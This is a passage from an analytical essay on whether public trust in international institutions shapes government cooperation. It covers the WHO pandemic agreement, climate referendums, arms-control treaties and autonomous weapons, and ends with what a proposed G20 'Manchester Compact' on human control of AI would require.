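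But few people can have known about that promise when borders closed in 2020. If a fifth of British people had heard both the WHO's advice and the promise, the 23-point fall in support that the experiment found in Britain would have been less than 5 points across the whole population. Only some of the people who had heard both would have voted on the issue.

Voters have more influence when a commitment requires a new law. In June 2021, 51.6 percent of Swiss voters rejected a law meant to help the country meet its target under the Paris climate agreement. Two years later, 59 percent approved a different climate law that relied more on subsidies and imposed no new taxes. Opinion of the Paris agreement or the UN is unlikely to have changed that much in two years, so the cost to households probably mattered more.

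### Why governments usually have room

The UN Secretary-General is the official keeper of more than 500 multilateral treaties, most of which few voters could name. Governments can also approve many agreements without a difficult vote. The British government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, but Parliament doesn't have to vote. American presidents make most international agreements as executive agreements, which don't need the two-thirds Senate vote required for treaties.

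Even when policy matches public opinion, opinion may not have caused the policy. Leaders can win people over to a policy they have already chosen. For example, governments that want to cooperate with an institution may speak well of it, which could raise public trust and so produce a correlation between trust and cooperation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is close to a counterexample to the claim that governments cooperate only when the public trusts the institution in charge. The US Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, days before its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, came into existence. People could not yet trust an inspectorate that had no record, and few are likely to have formed a view of it since. Yet members have paid for its inspections, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

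This exception has limits. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, and many armies no longer thought these weapons were worth much, so giving them up was relatively easy. Americans may also have trusted the senators and generals who backed the treaty. But trusting them is different from trusting an international institution, and every new institution starts without a reputation of its own.

### The Pandemic Agreement without the United States

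The WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as legally binding, on 20 May 2025. President Trump had announced that January, on his first day back in office, that the United States would leave the organisation. According to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the country stopped its funding, withdrew its staff and completed its exit on 22 January 2026. One official reason was that the WHO couldn't show it was independent of political influence from its members. Ines, the fictional nurse in Lisbon, distrusts it for the same reason.

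YouGov (2025) surveyed 3,475 US adults the day after the announcement and found that 50 percent opposed withdrawal, 29 percent supported it and 20 percent were unsure. Thirty-eight percent strongly opposed it, while 18 percent strongly supported it. The Program for Public Consultation's *Bipartisan Majorities Oppose US Disengaging from UN Agencies* reports that majorities of both Republicans and Democrats favoured US membership in eight major UN agencies, including the WHO.

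Public opinion could still have contributed indirectly. Republicans trust the WHO less than Democrats do, so a Republican president was unlikely to lose much support by attacking it. Many Republicans may have mildly favoured membership but cared far more about other issues, or trusted Trump's judgement on this one. That would fit Walter's account, in which a politician's decision to attack an institution matters more than the average citizen's opinion of it.

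The other members adopted the agreement without the United States, but they can't put it into practice until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that negotiators have failed to reach consensus since July 2025. The deadline is now May 2027, after another round of talks in November 2026, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

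The dispute is largely about trust between governments rather than public trust. African countries want pathogen samples and data to stay under national or regional control. To use them, manufacturers would have to accept conditions on access and sign a contract with the WHO to share the benefits. Algeria, speaking for the African group, warned that a system in which sharing benefits was optional "will not earn the trust of those who provide the materials". Pakistan argued that countries will share quickly when they can see what they get in return.

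The negotiations over the WHO pandemic agreement's annex are evidence that public trust is not sufficient for cooperation. Focaldata found that trust in the WHO was high and rising in 2026. Governments still repeatedly failed to agree on the annex, and who gets the vaccines remains unsettled. They may still reach an agreement in 2027.

The WHO's future also depends on more than public opinion in the United States, which left the organization. In *After Exit*, Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) asks why some institutions decay after the United States withdraws and others survive. He explains the difference mainly by whether other states take the lead and how much authority the institution has. Public trust might strengthen an institution's authority, but it can't replace the money and staff that the United States withdrew.

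### Japan and the nuclear ban

Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended their first review conference in New York on 4 December 2026. They adopted a declaration calling on other countries to join and rejecting nuclear deterrence, the idea that nuclear weapons prevent attacks by threatening retaliation (*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026)). They also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing. But they put off creating a trust fund, and the nuclear powers stayed outside the treaty, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

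Japan's government hasn't joined the treaty either, although between half and three quarters of Japanese people have supported joining, depending on the poll. It has even stayed away from meetings it could have attended as an observer. In 2022 its reason was that no nuclear-armed state had joined, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center. Pressure to attend grew after an organisation of Japanese atomic bomb survivors won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, but Arms Control Today reports that Japan was absent again in 2025.

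Japan's government can stay out of the treaty because people who want to join don't necessarily base their vote on it. When Baron and his colleagues asked in 2019, most of the governing party's own supporters wanted Japan to join. Some presumably thought the economy or the alliance with the United States mattered more.

Trust in the UN doesn't explain Japanese opinion of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons very well. In Pew's 2026 survey, more Japanese people viewed the UN unfavourably than favourably, yet the Japanese public has supported the treaty, which was negotiated at the UN. Swedes viewed the UN more favourably than any other public surveyed, but Sweden hasn't joined the treaty. A country's dependence on nuclear protection predicts whether its government will sign much better than its public's opinion of the UN does.

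### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 its members failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, they asked a group of experts to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding.

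Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on a mandate to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up about 77 percent of its members, more than enough to win a majority vote.

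The United States favoured voluntary norms, even though most Americans in the University of Maryland's 2025 survey supported a treaty banning these weapons. Public pressure on the government was probably much weaker than the survey suggests, because most voters never saw the briefing that respondents read. Few politicians had tried to make the treaty a campaign issue.

Under the consensus rule, public opinion could matter most in the countries whose governments object. Even overwhelming support in Austria or Mexico, which both wanted binding rules, can't remove an American or Russian veto. Americans could elect someone who would drop the objection, but Russians have no realistic way to vote their government out, so their trust in international institutions hardly affects the outcome.

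States could negotiate a treaty in another forum without the objectors, as they did with the nuclear weapons ban. Its terms would probably be stronger, but the militaries that matter most would be free to ignore it.

### Do policymakers know what the public wants?

Public support can't influence a politician who doesn't know about it. In *Misreading the Public* (1999), Steven Kull and I. M. Destler compared interviews with American policymakers to polling data. Many of the policymakers believed the public wanted to withdraw from world affairs, but polls showed majority support for the UN and for the US doing its fair share in international efforts. Kull now directs the Maryland programme that found bipartisan support for staying in UN agencies. A Just Security review of American polls also found that people in both parties reject isolationism.

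To test policymakers' beliefs about public support for climate action, researchers asked people attending the 2024 UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi what share of the world's population would give 1 percent of their income to fight climate change. The average guess was about 37 percent. In the global survey by Andre and colleagues, 69 percent had said they would.

Politicians also misjudge opinion on domestic issues. Broockman and Skovron (2018) found that American state politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and later research found a similar bias in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians hear more from conservative constituents. People who hate an international institution may also write to their representative more often than those who mildly approve of it, which would make public opinion look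 more hostile than it is.

Low guesses of public support aren't always mistakes, though. A politician wants to know what voters will tolerate after a year of higher bills and hostile advertising. For that, 37 percent might be a better forecast than 69 percent.

It is also unclear whether correcting politicians' beliefs about public opinion would change what they do. In a 2008 experiment, Butler and Nickerson sent randomly chosen legislators in New Mexico the results of a poll of their constituents about a spending proposal. Those legislators were more likely than others to vote as their constituents wanted. But in two later experiments, Kalla and Porter offered American officials reports on local opinion, and many never looked at them. The offer didn't make officials' beliefs more accurate. Both studies concerned domestic politics. Knowing public opinion might matter less on a treaty, because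 a leader also has to consider what other governments will accept.

### What would the Manchester Compact need?

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

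- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

Under the last guardrail, public confidence is a goal of the agreement rather than a condition for reaching it. The guardrail also concerns confidence in AI itself. People could trust AI without trusting any international institution, or distrust AI and trust the inspectors for that reason.

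No step towards the Compact strictly requires a referendum, but some require more public consent than others.

| Step | Who has to agree | How much public opinion could matter |
|---|---|---|
| The UK's AI Security Institute publishes standards for discussion | The British government | Very little |
| G20 leaders sign a declaration | All G20 governments | Little, unless a leader expects attacks at home |
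| Developers let outside experts test their models | Companies, if testing is voluntary | Some, through companies' reputations |
| Countries make the guardrails law | National legislatures | A lot in democracies |
| Countries sign a binding treaty with an inspectorate | Governments, and often legislatures | Most, especially if the treaty has visible costs |

G20 leaders normally issue declarations, which need no ratification, so they could adopt the Compact in that form even if their citizens had never heard of it. The institute plans to publish its standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

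The first obstacles are therefore other governments and companies. ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on a Politico article, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable. American voters split 51 to 49 on whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, so an American president could probably join or refuse without defying a clear majority.

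Britain also plans to seek this agreement before it introduces its own dedicated AI law, despite pressure in Parliament for stronger oversight at home (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). British politicians would then not have to defend specific rules and costs until later, which may make an agreement quicker to reach. But other governments won't learn whether British voters accept those costs until after they have signed.

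If leaders can adopt a declaration without a vote, their successors can drop it the same way. Broad public support would give a later government some reason to keep the Compact, but only if voters knew it existed and an opposition party was willing to criticise the government for dropping it. Americans' support for WHO membership wasn't enough to keep the United States in the organisation, which it had belonged to since 1948.
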